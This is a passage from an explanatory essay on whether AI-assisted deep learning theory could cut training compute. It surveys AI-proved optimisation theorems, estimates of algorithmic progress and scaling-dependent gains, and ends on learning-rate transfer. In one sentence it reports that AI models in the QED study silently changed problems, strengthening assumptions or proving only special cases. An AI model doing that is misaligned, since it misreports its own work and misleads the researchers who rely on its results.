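| The sharpness rises in linear and tiny networks | Proof | Yes, once someone chose the network |
| The sharpness rises in realistic networks | Open question | Not yet, because nobody knows what to assume |

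The prover would have saved Damian and colleagues a lot of effort. But the descent lemma was already a theorem, and researchers could discover that real networks break its condition only by measuring the sharpness during training, not by proving more theorems.

The wrong simplification can even hide the effect. In an infinitely wide network whose weights hardly move during training, the sharpness doesn't rise. A prover that worked only on such networks could have proved any number of theorems without discovering the edge of stability.

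Later work suggests that rigour was not the main obstacle either. Cohen and colleagues' informal argument nearly reproduces the main conclusion of the 2022 theorem and also covers several directions at once. A prover asked to extend the theorem to several directions would have had to deal with the chaotic swings, which the informal argument avoids by analysing the average path instead of the exact one.

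Damian and colleagues left some problems that are almost ready to give to an automated prover, such as whether their result can be extended to hold for longer, or used to prove that training converges. Solving these would make the theory more rigorous, but it's hard to see how it would change the way anyone trains a network. The existing theory has mostly explained practices that engineers already used. For example, it gives a plausible reason why gradually raising the learning rate at the start of training allows a higher rate later.

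Automating proofs could still help indirectly, by letting theorists try dozens of sets of assumptions in a week and keep the weakest ones that give the result they want. AI systems can also do informal derivations and write the code for experiments. But if a system also chooses the assumptions and runs the experiments, it is doing general AI research, and any speed-up no longer comes from automated mathematics alone.

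One example can't settle premise 2, and this one may favor learning mechanics too much, since Jeremy Cohen, who led the 2021 measurements, is one of the fourteen authors who present it as a success. But the ten open directions that Simon and colleagues list point to the same conclusion. They include what a theory of natural data would look like, how to define the features a network learns, and how to judge whether two networks have learned similar features. As written, none of the ten is precise enough to state in Lean. The question about scaling laws comes closest to having an easy check, because anyone can compare a proposed formula for the exponents with measured values, but that check is an experiment. Simon and colleagues also tell newcomers that a useful idea for thinking about a type of problem is generally worth more than a difficult theorem. On this evidence, missing proofs are one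 of the smaller obstacles to the theory.

### Whether such a theory is possible or needed

Many people doubt that there is a theory of deep learning to find, because capable researchers have worked on the problem for decades without finding one. Simon and colleagues reply that deep learning's practical success is recent, that it has given theorists many new regularities to explain, and that the field now has more people from more backgrounds. They add that major sciences have usually taken at least several decades to develop. The edge of stability gives their reply some support, since a good partial explanation followed within two years of the measurement.

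Sceptics also say that the networks theorists understand are primitive compared with a large language model. The paper acknowledges that a full account will take a long time, but predicts that theories of small parts will be useful sooner. Such partial theories would be enough for the argument about AI progress, because a better rule for the learning rate alone could save compute. For the same reason, it matters little here if a theory of weights misses a model's high-level behaviour, such as its goals or personality. The paper leaves that to other fields, comparing learning mechanics to physics, the study of mechanisms inside trained networks to biology, and the study of behaviour to psychology.

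Another objection is that AI will understand itself before people do, so human theorists needn't bother. Simon and colleagues answer that theory is already useful, that people will need a theory they can read in order to oversee AI systems, and that breakthroughs are more likely to come from human experts working with AI than from AI alone. They made the last prediction in April 2026, before that year's biggest results in mathematics, and it looks less certain now. But people who hope that AI will speed up the theory can accept the objection, because it assumes that AI will be good at developing theory.

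*Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)* softens an earlier review that had doubted the stronger versions of the paper's claims. After a return to the literature, it describes parts of the work on infinitely wide and deep networks as much more interesting than expected. This counts in the field's favour, although work can be interesting without being useful to engineers.

The most important objection for premise 2 is that the field needs a theory of data instead of a theory of networks. One response is that it needs both. The no-free-lunch theorem shows that no learning method can generalise on completely arbitrary data, so any explanation of why networks do well has to assume something about the data they learn from. Theorists often assume inputs drawn at random from a bell curve because this makes the calculations possible. Experiments are again needed to show whether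 the results carry over to real text.

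## What AI has proved about optimisation and learning so far

AI systems have already proved new theorems in optimisation and statistics, two fields that deep learning theory draws on heavily. Most of these theorems concern simple statistical models or convex functions, which are shaped like a single bowl. At least one is about neural networks. None has visibly changed how engineers train networks.

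### Step sizes for gradient descent

In August 2025 Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI tested whether GPT-5 Pro could improve a theorem from a recent paper, as he describes in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025). The theorem is about gradient descent with a fixed step size s on a convex function whose curvature never exceeds k. Gradient descent reaches the minimum whenever s is below 2/k, the same threshold as at the edge of stability. The theorem addresses a new question: for which step sizes does each step lower the loss by no more than the step before it? The first version of the original paper proved that this holds for s up to 1/k and showed that it can fail above 1.75/k.

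Bubeck uploaded that version and asked for a better condition. After about 18 minutes GPT-5 Pro returned a proof that works for s up to 1.5/k. It compares two consecutive steps. If Δ is the change in the gradient from one step to the next, standard inequalities for convex functions show that the first step lowers the loss by more than the second, by at least

(1.5/k − s) × ‖Δ‖²

This can't be negative when s is at most 1.5/k. Bubeck checked the proof and read the model's reasoning to make sure it had not searched the web. He estimated that most experts would have needed a few days.

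The later version of the human-written paper, *Are Convex Optimization Curves Convex?* (2025), had already improved on the AI's result by proving the theorem for s up to 1.75/k, which is the best possible. Bubeck adds that OpenAI's internal models, which can think for a few hours, derived 1.75/k from the question alone. The theorem describes the shape of the loss curve and doesn't offer a way to reduce the loss faster. It also doesn't cover training at the edge of stability, where s is about 2 divided by the sharpness, outside the range of both the human theorem and the AI one.

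A more impressive case concerns how fast gradient descent can converge when the step size can vary. With a fixed step size, doubling the number of steps halves the worst-case error, which is the gap between the loss and its minimum on the least favourable convex function. Mixing short and long steps helps because short steps are slow on gentle slopes and long ones overshoot in narrow bowls. Jason Altschuler and Pablo Parrilo found a mixture, the silver schedule, that divides the error by about 2.41 (1 + √2) when the number of steps doubles. They conjectured that no schedule chosen in advance could do better in the long run. Until August 2026, nobody had ruled out a schedule that divides the error by 4, as Nesterov's 1983 method does by adding momentum, which makes each step partly continue the previous one.

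Ma and Chen (2026), in *A lower bound for stepsize-based acceleration of gradient descent*, lowered the ceiling to about 3.82 with a proof they credit to GPT-5.6 Sol Pro working under their guidance. Further results lowered it to 2.73. On 8 September, less than four weeks after Ma and Chen's paper, Ye and Liu (2026), in *Silver Rate Is (Almost) Optimal for Gradient Descent*, lowered it to 2.41, apart from a correction that shrinks slowly as the number of steps grows. Their theorem doesn't cover schedules with negative step sizes.

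Proofs of this kind construct, for every schedule, a function on which that schedule does badly. In the construction behind the 2.73 result, the direction of the gradient stayed fixed between certain chosen steps. Ye and Liu report that they traced the difference between 1 + √3, which is about 2.73, and 1 + √2 to a single factor of 2 in this construction. They guessed that a path that bends would remove it, and took the idea to GPT-6 Astra. Over several rounds, with Astra doing the detailed calculations, they arrived at a function on which the gradient turns along a circular arc. So people posed the problem, found the weak point and had the idea for fixing it. This is excellent work on a question that experts had been unable to settle, but it proves a limit on how well schedules can do. It could save researchers from looking for a better schedule in convex problems, where momentum already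 beats every schedule the theorem covers.

Two other papers deal with noisy gradients, which are closer to practice because engineers train on random batches. *Exact Theory and Optimal Stepsizes for Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) derives the best step sizes for noisy convex problems. The researchers first found the worst case and the proof numerically. ChatGPT then checked algebra, proposed exact formulas and helped to produce a second, equivalent proof. Of these results, the step sizes come closest to practical advice, but they shrink as training goes on, and engineers already reduce the learning rate in this way.

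The other paper, *How AI settled the complexity of the oldest SGD algorithm* (2026), is about a method for solving linear equations that uses one randomly chosen equation at a time. The human authors reduced their question to an inequality, and an AI system proved a version of it that was too weak to settle the question. The AI's argument turned out to be nearly the best possible, so the weakness came from the human reduction. They then gave the whole question to publicly available models from Google and OpenAI. Although the question was elementary, they later noticed that their prompt hadn't made clear whether a constant in the desired bound could depend on the size of the problem.

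### Whether Nesterov's method settles down

Mathematicians have known since 1983 that Nesterov's method brings a convex loss down to its minimum. But a convex function can have many minima, like a valley with a flat floor, and nobody had proved that the method settles at one of them rather than drifting along the floor forever. Jang and Ryu (2025) proved that it does in *Point Convergence of Nesterov's Accelerated Gradient Method*, with a lot of help from GPT-5 Pro.

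They started with a continuous version of the method, which resembles a ball rolling on the graph of the loss while friction fades. Let X be the position at time t, v the velocity, f(X) the loss and f* its minimum. For any minimum z, earlier researchers had defined a kind of energy,

E(z) = t²(f(X) − f*) + ½‖tv + 2(X − z)‖²

and shown that it never increases, so it approaches a limit. Now suppose that the ball keeps coming back close to two different minima, y and z. Subtracting E(z) from E(y) cancels the terms that are hard to control and leaves

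tD′ + 2D = E(y) − E(z)

where D is the squared distance from X to y minus the squared distance from X to z, and D′ is its rate of change. The right-hand side approaches a limit, and from this one can show that D does too. But when the ball is near y, D is about −d², where d is the distance between the two minima, and when the ball is near z, D is about +d². Both can be true in the long run only if d is zero, so there was only one minimum to return to.

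The proof is short, and Jang and Ryu say that people could have found it, but Ryu and several colleagues had tried and missed the subtraction. About 80% of GPT-5 Pro's arguments were wrong, and Jang and Ryu threw those out and developed the promising ones. They later found that a single prompt, with a mild hint about comparing pairs of possible resting points, produced a correct proof on the third try. The model failed when they asked directly about the method that computers run, which moves in separate steps, but succeeded once they gave it the continuous proof to adapt. Another group, building on Jang and Ryu's first announcement, independently proved the same result for the method with separate steps.

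Jang and Ryu also had to withdraw a claim about what happens with less friction. The AI-generated argument for it was wrong, and they had checked it less carefully because the claim was not their main result.

The theorem doesn't change Nesterov's method. It describes what happens as the number of steps goes to infinity, so it doesn't help an engineer who stops training after a fixed number of steps.

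### Learning from data

In 2019, researchers constructed simple cases where, surprisingly, a learning method gets worse on average when it gets more data. In these cases the model was misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters described the true source of the data. The review *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021) asked whether this can also happen when some setting is exactly right and the method is maximum likelihood, which picks the parameters that make the observed data most probable.

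*On Learning-Curve Monotonicity for Maximum Likelihood Estimators* (Sellke and Yin, 2025) shows that more data always helps in several standard cases. An unreleased version of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro proved the main theorem, and the public version later proved it on its first attempt. Sellke and Yin suggested no proof strategies. They asked follow-up questions, such as whether the result held in higher dimensions, and they checked the proofs and edited the paper. The only mathematical mistake they found was a reversed inequality, which did not affect the rest.

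In the simplest case, the data come from a bell curve with a known centre and an unknown width. With ten samples, the fitted curve's average loss is 0.073 above the true curve's, according to their formula. An eleventh sample reduces this excess to 0.064. Going from 100 samples to 101 reduces it by only about 0.00005. The theorem guarantees that every extra sample helps, but by less than the one before.

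The theorem doesn't explain the exponents in scaling laws, and Sellke and Yin describe the work on scaling laws as "largely orthogonal" to theirs. The theorem also assumes that some setting of the parameters describes the source of the data exactly, which isn't true of a language model.

The machine learning theorists Michael Kearns and Aaron Roth used AI to write a whole paper. In *How AI is changing the nature of mathematical research* (Amazon Science, March 2026), they describe producing 50 pages in three weeks in summer 2025, work that would normally have taken months. They had invented the problem, in which each learner in a network fits a linear model but sees only some features of the data. They asked the AI to prove that in a long enough chain of learners, whose features together cover the data, at least one quickly gets close to the best possible linear model. They already knew roughly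 how the proofs should go, and the AI filled in the details. It also found a small lemma, new to them, that simplified one of the main arguments. In later papers, they write, AI contributed ideas that were crucial to the results.

Kearns and Roth estimate that the AI's proofs were right about three-quarters of the time. If a paper needs ten lemmas and each independently has a 75% chance of being right, all ten will be right only about 6% of the time, so an expert has to check every one. They also found that the models could not identify which results were interesting or useful. Their experience is good evidence that AI speeds up theorists who have already decided what to prove. It doesn't show whether the resulting theorems help anyone train a network, and the learners in their paper were linear.

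### A theorem about neural networks, and checking in Lean

*Two ReLU Layers is All You Need* (2026) proves that networks using the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, need only two layers to compute certain functions exactly. An earlier computational proof had shown that two layers are enough for one such function, finding the largest of twelve numbers. The human authors supplied the overall strategy, and AI proved some of the main lemmas. Claude Opus 5.5 helped extensively with one of the two proofs and then translated it into Lean with little human intervention. Two other groups proved the theorem at about the same time.

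AI helped to answer this precise question about neural networks. The theorem shows which functions a network can compute with some choice of weights, but not whether gradient descent would find those weights or how much computing that would take.

Lean played a smaller part in most of the other cases, where experts mainly checked the proofs by reading them. *Optimal Recursive Composition and Dyadic Phase Laws for Gradient Descent* (2026), another paper on step sizes, used AI to help write Lean code, but its formalisation assumes some earlier results on gradient descent without proving them in Lean. Readers still have to trust those results, and the next team will have to assume them again or formalise them. A good Lean library of optimisation and learning theory would remove much of this work, because each new proof could build on theorems already checked in Lean.

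People would still need to read the statement of each theorem, especially its assumptions, which matter most in this field. *QED* (An, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested a system of AI agents on 18 research problems proposed by experts. The system solved five, none of them in learning theory. The paper also reports that, during development, models sometimes changed the problem without saying so, for instance by strengthening an assumption or proving only a special case. A theorem about training can easily lose its value this way. If a model adds the assumption that the loss is convex, the proof may be correct but not apply to neural networks.

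### From convex functions to real networks

A function is convex if a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. Every local minimum of such a function is also a global one, as *Geometric Optimisation on Manifolds with Applications to Deep Learning* (2022) explains, so gradient descent cannot get stuck at a worse local minimum. Like the descent lemma, the step-size theorems above also assume that the curvature never exceeds some bound k.

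Even the two-weight network described earlier, whose output is abx, has a loss with neither property. Suppose the target output is x and the loss is ½(ab − 1)². The loss is zero when both weights are 1 and also when both are −1. Halfway between these points, both weights are 0 and the loss is ½, so the line joining the two minima passes below the graph. The gradient is also zero there, so gradient descent that started exactly at that point would never move.

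The curvature has no upper limit either. Wherever the loss is zero, the sharpness is a² + b², which is 2 when both weights are 1 but about 100 when a is 10 and b is 0.1. The stability threshold for the step size is 1 at the first point and about 0.02 at the second, although both networks compute the same function. A theorem that assumes a bound k on the curvature doesn't apply to this loss as a whole.

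The second gap is between the worst case and the typical case. Ye and Liu prove their limit by constructing, for any learning-rate schedule, a function on which that schedule does no better than the limit. A language model's loss is not constructed to make its schedule do badly, so a schedule could do better on that loss than the limit allows.

Convex theory is still useful. Momentum has its roots in it, and engineers routinely use momentum to train real networks. But a convex theorem can only suggest such a method, and engineers have to run experiments to find out whether it works on a network. AI that proves convex theorems faster would give them more methods to test but wouldn't make the tests cheaper.

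### Why so few of the theorems concern deep networks

AI companies' choice of problems partly explains this. The ten results that OpenAI published in August 2026 came from fields such as high-dimensional geometry, coding theory, group theory and lattice cryptography, according to the announcement as quoted by Human Progress. Neither optimisation nor learning theory is on the list. All ten problems had been stuck for at least a decade, and hardly any questions about deep networks are that old. Those about the edge of stability, for example, date only from 2021.

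But academics chose many of the problems described above, and they could have given the same models any question they liked. Lack of interest is not a convincing explanation either, since several of these people work on machine learning theory, including some at OpenAI. A company might also keep secret a theorem that made training cheaper. The published cases can't rule this out, and if it has happened, the public record understates what AI has done.

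A shortage of precise questions fits the evidence better. In most of these cases, somebody had written down a conjecture or a yes-or-no question before the AI started. When the goal is vague, a system may fall back on what people have already made precise. *Mathematics with large language models as provers and verifiers* (2025) gave its system the guideline "improve gradient descent in machine learning". All the statements the system produced to work on were about convex functions. They included the 1.75/k theorem and its counterexample, both of which people had already published.

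The yearly Conference on Learning Theory (COLT) publishes open problems, which are an obvious source of better questions. *VALG* (2026) tested a system of AI agents for machine learning theory on nine subproblems from five of the 2026 problems. The topics were tensor decomposition, the complexity of learning, estimating an average from one-bit messages, privacy, and online optimisation, in which decisions arrive one at a time. None of these is about training deep networks. The paper also argues that people in this field have to work out the problem, the theorem and the proof together, so when a proof fails the system can change the theorem and try again. That suits a field without settled questions, but the changed theorem may no longer answer what the experts asked.

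AI may also be able to help write the questions. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an invitation to mathematicians, describes how one of Anthropic's Claude models wrote about 200 pages of open problems in one night in July 2026. The problems that passed an audit started a public list. During the audit, GPT-5.6 Sol found a gap in a published proof and proposed a repair. These problems are about making AI safe rather than making training cheaper, but deep learning theorists could use AI in the same way to write the precise questions about training needed to test premise 2.

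## Which past improvements made training more efficient

To judge how theory might save computing power, it helps to know what has saved it so far. Engineers have changed nearly every part of a language model since 2012, but nobody measured the savings at the time. Researchers have had to estimate them afterwards, either from published models or by training old designs again. In the most detailed study, two changes account for most of the saving in large training runs, and the many smaller refinements account for surprisingly little.

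### How fast the compute requirement falls

To estimate algorithmic progress from published models, researchers need each model's training compute, release date and a measure of its performance. Companies often keep the compute secret, and few benchmarks stay useful for long because new models soon get nearly everything right. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes two ways to work with the available data. Researchers can pick a level of performance, find the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model, and draw a trend line through them. Or they can fit a formula in which performance depends on both compute and date, and see how much of the improvement the date explains.

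Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, fitted such a formula to models from 2012 to 2023. They estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3), which means efficiency grew by a factor of about 2.7 a year (1.8 to 6.3). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still gives a factor of 2 to 6 a year. Epoch AI quotes a much wider interval of 1.5 to 64, based on updated data.

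*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines many benchmarks into one scale to compare models never tested on the same benchmark. Its main estimate is that training efficiency rises by a factor of 6 a year. The estimate ranges from 2 to 50 depending on which family of models the paper uses to work out how performance rises with compute, and two alternative methods give 10 and 20.

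The highest well-known figure comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) fits trend lines to models from 2023 to 2025. The median line gives a factor of 16 a year, and a weighted average gives about 60. The paper's overall guess is 20, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200. In one example, Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and outperformed it with roughly a tenth of the training compute.

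Much of the disagreement arises because the estimates measure different things. MIRI's figure measures catch-up, meaning how quickly later developers can match a score that somebody has already reached. Later developers can train on the output of a stronger model, which the developer of the world's best model cannot do. DistilBERT, an early example of this technique, kept 97% of the original model's capabilities and needed about 3% of its training compute, according to Epoch AI. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) estimates that improvements shared across the industry cut compute by a factor of only 7.5 over its sample period, while the compute needed to reach modest levels of capability fell by a factor of up to 8,000.

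The two estimates also measure different things. The 2024 estimate covers only pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. MIRI's uses the benchmark scores of finished models, which reflect post-training as well (further training on, for example, problems with checkable answers), but it mostly leaves out the compute spent on that phase. Many recent models also reason at length before they answer, which raises their scores without adding to training compute. A commenter under *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* added that newer models are more likely to have been tuned to the benchmarks. The lines are also noisy, with the compute requirement falling by a factor of about 2 a year at one score level and about 30,000 at another.

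The 2024 paper, which fitted a formula, assumed that every company's methods are equally good at any given date. Parker Whitfill argues that this could bias the estimate badly in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower. Epoch AI's newsletter reviews the evidence, calls it "pretty shoddy", and gives a best guess of a factor of 10 a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. The data support growth of several times a year, but not a much more precise estimate. The catch-up figures matter least to the argument about theory, because copying a stronger model doesn't require a theory of training.

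### Taking a modern model apart

None of these estimates shows which innovations saved compute. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by putting old components back into a modern Transformer. They changed one component at a time, retuned the learning rate, and compared how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3. The network was tiny, with 3.6 million weights, and reaching that loss took about 10^15 operations.

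| Change | What the component does | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalising before each layer's main computation instead of after it | Keeps the numbers passing between layers at a steady size | 1.87 |
| AdamW instead of plain gradient descent with momentum | Turns gradients into changes of the weights | 1.67 |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal encoding | Marks each token's position in the text | 1.44 |
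| SwiGLU instead of GeLU | Supplies the nonlinear function inside a layer | 1.17 |
| RMSNorm instead of LayerNorm | A simpler form of normalisation | 1.09 |
| Newer learning-rate schedules | Change the step size during training | Under 1.05 |

None of these changes halves the compute. Gundlach and colleagues also noticed that papers proposing an innovation tend to report larger gains than later papers that test it alongside others.

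Multiplying the separate gains together overstates the total. When researchers put back four old components at once (the activation function, the normalisation, the position encoding and the learning-rate schedule), they measured a factor of 1.33, although the separate results predicted 3.55. In a longer comparison, from an older kind of network to the modern Transformer, the predicted factor was 21.7 and the measured one was 7.9. This is largely the same shortfall, since the longer comparison includes the four components. The researchers explain it by saying that parts of a network are designed to work together. A Model T engine would run worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, so swapping only the engine would overstate how much engines had improved.

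Part of the shortfall may come from the measurement method, though. The figure of 1.33 comes from comparing curves fitted to many training runs. Comparing individual runs gives 2.7, which is much closer to the prediction.

A later experiment at a larger scale also found modest gains from changes to the model. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, took one published training recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained models on combinations of the two with up to 10^19 operations. On a set of fairly easy benchmarks, six years of better recipes made training 3.7 times as efficient, and six years of better text made it 12 times as efficient. These savings also overlap, because the jointly measured gain was a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15 over six years, which is less than the 44 that comes from multiplying 3.7 by 12.

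Gundlach and colleagues used estimates from other papers for the improvements they had not tested: a factor of 3 for better data, 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens, and 2 for mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks. Multiplying these by the 7.9 from their own tests gives about 76. The 2024 estimate implies a total factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023, which leaves a factor of about 290 unexplained.

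### Gains that grow with scale

The experiments above took place on small models, and a saving can be much larger on big ones. Suppose that the reducible loss, the part above the floor E, falls as compute to the power −0.05 with an old method and to the power −0.06 with a new one, and that the two methods tie at compute C0. To match a run of the new method with compute C, the old method needs an amount C′ that satisfies

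(C′/C0)^0.05 = (C/C0)^0.06

This gives C′/C0 = (C/C0)^1.2, so the compute-equivalent gain is

C′/C = (C/C0)^0.2

The gain is about 4 at a thousand times C0 and about 16 at a million times C0. A scale-invariant gain of 2 is larger than this up to 32 times C0 and smaller beyond that. Below C0 the new method is worse than the old one, and at a thousandth of C0 it takes four times as much compute, so a laboratory that tested it only on small networks would reject it.

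Gundlach and colleagues found a difference of this kind between the Transformer and its predecessor as the dominant language-modelling architecture, the LSTM (long short-term memory network). An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries a running summary forward, while a Transformer can look back at every earlier token directly. The researchers trained both at a range of sizes up to about 29 million weights. The reducible loss fell with an exponent of 0.067 for the LSTM, 0.089 for a Transformer with its original components and 0.093 for a modern one. The switch of architecture therefore changed the exponent much more than the refinements since 2017, which had little effect on it.

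In the example, the ratio 0.089/0.067 is about 1.33, so the gain from the switch grows as compute to the power 0.33, or roughly tenfold for each thousandfold increase in compute. The gain is about 6 in the paper's small experiments. For 2023, the paper assumes a budget of about 1.3 × 10^22 operations, taken from a trend line through Epoch AI's database of notable models, though the largest runs that year used far more. The assumed budget is about 13 million times the compute of the small experiments, which multiplies the gain by a little over 200, to about 1,300.

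Part of that factor belongs to a second change, in how engineers divide compute between the size of the model and the amount of data. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended that the number of weights should grow as compute to the power 0.73 and the number of tokens only as compute to the power 0.27. In 2022 the DeepMind researchers behind a model called Chinchilla concluded that the two should grow at similar rates. Gundlach and colleagues put both rules into the DeepMind scaling law, L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b, with E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. For 1.3 × 10^22 operations, their formulas give roughly these results:

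| Rule | Weights | Tokens | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited data | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan | 50 billion | 43 billion | 0.09 | 0.43 | 2.22 |
| Chinchilla | 5.8 billion | 370 billion | 0.19 | 0.24 | 2.12 |

Kaplan's rule produces a very large model trained on too little data. The Chinchilla rule matches that model's loss with 3.7 times less compute, and at ten times the scale the same formulas give a factor of about 8. The two rules are about equally good near 10^20 operations, so the difference was easy to miss in smaller experiments.

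Dividing the 1,300 by 3.7 for the Chinchilla rule leaves a factor of 352 for the move from LSTMs to Transformers. All scale-invariant improvements, including mixture of experts, contribute a factor of 2.6. Multiplying the three factors gives about 3,360, down from 6,930 in the first version of the paper. On a logarithmic scale, which lets the shares add up, the move to Transformers accounts for 72% of the gain and the Chinchilla rule for 16%. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) calculates that the scale-invariant part is about 9% a year, far below every estimate of overall progress.

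This means that a rate of algorithmic progress depends on the baseline and on how fast compute grows. In a series of ever larger Transformers that all use a mixture of experts, efficiency grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stays at twice that of ordinary Transformers. The apparent progress comes entirely from building bigger models with an existing method. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* reports from the paper's first version that innovations which raise efficiency by a factor of 21,400 at the compute budget assumed for 2025 would have raised it by a factor of only 155 if compute had stayed at 10^18 operations.

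### How far to trust the extrapolation

Some of these figures rest on extending the LSTM curve by about five orders of magnitude, from runs that used less than 10^17 operations. Gundlach and colleagues tested making the gap between the two exponents 25% smaller or larger than they measured. If they hold the measured loss at 10^16 operations fixed, the total, originally 3,360, ranges from 485 to 35,860. If they hold the fitted coefficient fixed instead, it ranges from 17 to more than 2 million. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* gives the Transformer a much smaller gain, 10 to 50 at large scale. The ranking looks more reliable than the numbers, since the same two changes accounted for most of the progress in every variant of the sensitivity test.

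The comparison may also be unfair to the LSTM, because engineers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers, while Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. They acknowledge that better settings might narrow the gap or even change the exponents. Better settings have made a similar difference before. A 2025 paper used small batches and high momentum to get good results training Transformers with plain gradient descent, which researchers had long believed was hopeless for them.

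Some gains that the paper treats as constant probably grow with scale too. Forethought cites two papers on mixture of experts, one estimating a 7-fold efficiency gain at 10^22 operations and the other a 20-fold gain at 10^20. In both papers, the gain increases with compute. The estimates differ widely, but either would make scale-dependent gains an even larger share of the total.

Gundlach and colleagues' biggest omission is data. They ran no experiments on it and used a factor of 3 from earlier work, while Patel and Han measured a factor of 12. The two figures aren't directly comparable because they cover different periods and tests, and Patel and Han warn that careful filtering may matter less for large models, which can tolerate mediocre text. But Epoch AI points out that models improved in the year before its article although training compute hardly grew, which better data explains more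 easily than a method that needs scale. Gundlach and colleagues also stop at 2023 and leave out reinforcement learning, which has produced many of the gains since.

Counting operations doesn't capture all the benefits of a change. Some of the changes with small gains in the table make training more stable, and others, such as FlashAttention, save time and energy without changing the number of operations. Patel and Han argue that better model designs were valuable mainly because they made very large training runs possible. A change that prevents a run from collapsing at 10^25 operations may show no gain in a test at 10^15.

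*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that past progress favoured large scales, but suggests this was because compute was growing and researchers looked for methods suited to large runs. With a fixed compute budget, they might have found better ways to use small runs. If so, the record partly reflects what researchers looked for, and a theorist could still discover a large scale-invariant gain. So far, though, few published gains of this kind exceed a factor of 2.

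### What led to the largest gains

The Transformer came from experiment. Google researchers introduced it in 2017 and supported it with translation results, not a theorem about how its loss would fall as it grew. Direct evidence of a steeper scaling exponent came later, from a 2021 comparison on speech and then from work on text by Gundlach and colleagues. Existing theory gave little reason to expect this, since most theories of scaling exponents had attributed them to the data, not the architecture.

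The Chinchilla rule came from both experiment and mathematics, and the experiments were the harder part. DeepMind's researchers trained many models to find the constants in their formula. Finding the best split between weights and tokens for a fixed compute budget then took only a little calculus. Kaplan's rule also came from measurements, so careful experiments could still produce an answer that wasted most of the compute in large runs.

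The gains from data seem to have come almost entirely from experiments. Some of the best recent collections were built by training a classifier to predict which text will improve a model, and then checking whether it did. Patel and Han credit Ryan Greenblatt with observing that automated researchers could speed up this work by running the tests, without needing a theory. AdamW belongs with other optimisers as a more mixed case, but the explanations that Gundlach and colleagues cite for its advantage on Transformers appeared years after engineers had adopted it.

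This record counts against premise 3, that better theory yields better methods, at least for the past. Theory would have helped most with predicting scaling exponents. Deriving the DeepMind exponents in 2020 would have cut the cost of the largest runs several-fold for companies that followed Kaplan's rule. Predicting a method's exponent from its design, or from a few cheap runs, would be even more valuable. Experiments are least useful here, because small runs can rank two methods in the wrong order and large runs are too expensive to try on every idea. Alex Paino, who worked on pretraining GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, has said that many ideas look good at small scale and then fail at large scale. A reliable theory would let researchers catch these mistakes.

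By comparison, a theory that improved the constants would have to produce many separate gains of 10% or 40%, and the results from Gundlach and colleagues suggest that these would overlap. Engineers are also good at finding such gains by trial and error, because an improvement that doesn't depend on scale shows up in small experiments.

Scale-dependent improvements become easier to find as compute grows, so theory would often bring a discovery forward instead of making it possible. Forethought illustrates this with a world where nobody had discovered the Transformer. As training runs grew, even a badly built Transformer would have beaten the best LSTM by so much that somebody would have noticed. Theory would then save only the compute wasted before people found the improvement without it, which could be a year or two of large training runs but not the full factor of 352.

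It would also help to know whether more scaling exponents can be improved. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) reports that enlarging a network during training, and even one simple change to its architecture, gave savings that increased with scale. This contradicts a common belief that such changes affect only the constants. If the result holds in much larger runs, theorists will have at least one example of a better exponent to explain, and engineers might be able to use a successful explanation to choose which growth schedule to try next.

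## Predicting how training changes with model size

Most past improvements to training came from experiments, but theory came first for one widely used method of choosing the learning rate. Engineers can't afford to tune the learning rate on their largest models because each attempt requires an expensive training run, so they would like to tune it on a small model and reuse it on a large one. This works badly with the standard way of setting up a network. *Tensor Programs V* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2022) tested image classifiers with hidden layers of 256 to 8,192 units. The best learning rate changed roughly tenfold over that range, and the narrowest network's best rate gave very bad results in the widest one.

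Their solution, the maximal update parametrisation (μP), is a set of rules for changing the starting weights and learning rates as a network gets wider. The best learning rate barely changes under these rules, so engineers can copy it from a small model to a larger one, which is called hyperparameter transfer.

### Why wide networks need smaller steps

Consider a network with one hidden layer of n units. Its output is

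y = v₁h₁ + v₂h₂ + … + vₙhₙ

where the h's are the values of the hidden units and the v's are the output weights. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that each h is either +1 or −1. The weights are random before training, so the terms have random signs and mostly cancel. If each weight has size σ, the sum has a typical size of σ√n. Starting weights of size 1/√n therefore keep the output near 1 at any width, and engineers have followed this rule since the 1990s.

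The updates during training are not random. If g is the rate at which the loss rises with y, the gradient for vᵢ is ghᵢ. Adam, the optimiser that AdamW modifies, divides each gradient by its recent typical size, so its first step moves every weight by the learning rate η in the direction that lowers the loss. When g is positive, vᵢ changes by −ηhᵢ, and the output changes by

−η(h₁² + h₂² + … + hₙ²) = −ηn

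Every term has the same sign, so none of them cancel. With a learning rate of η = 0.001, one step moves the output by 0.1 in a network of 100 units and by 10 in a network of 10,000. The learning rate has to fall as 1/n for a step to have the same effect at every width.

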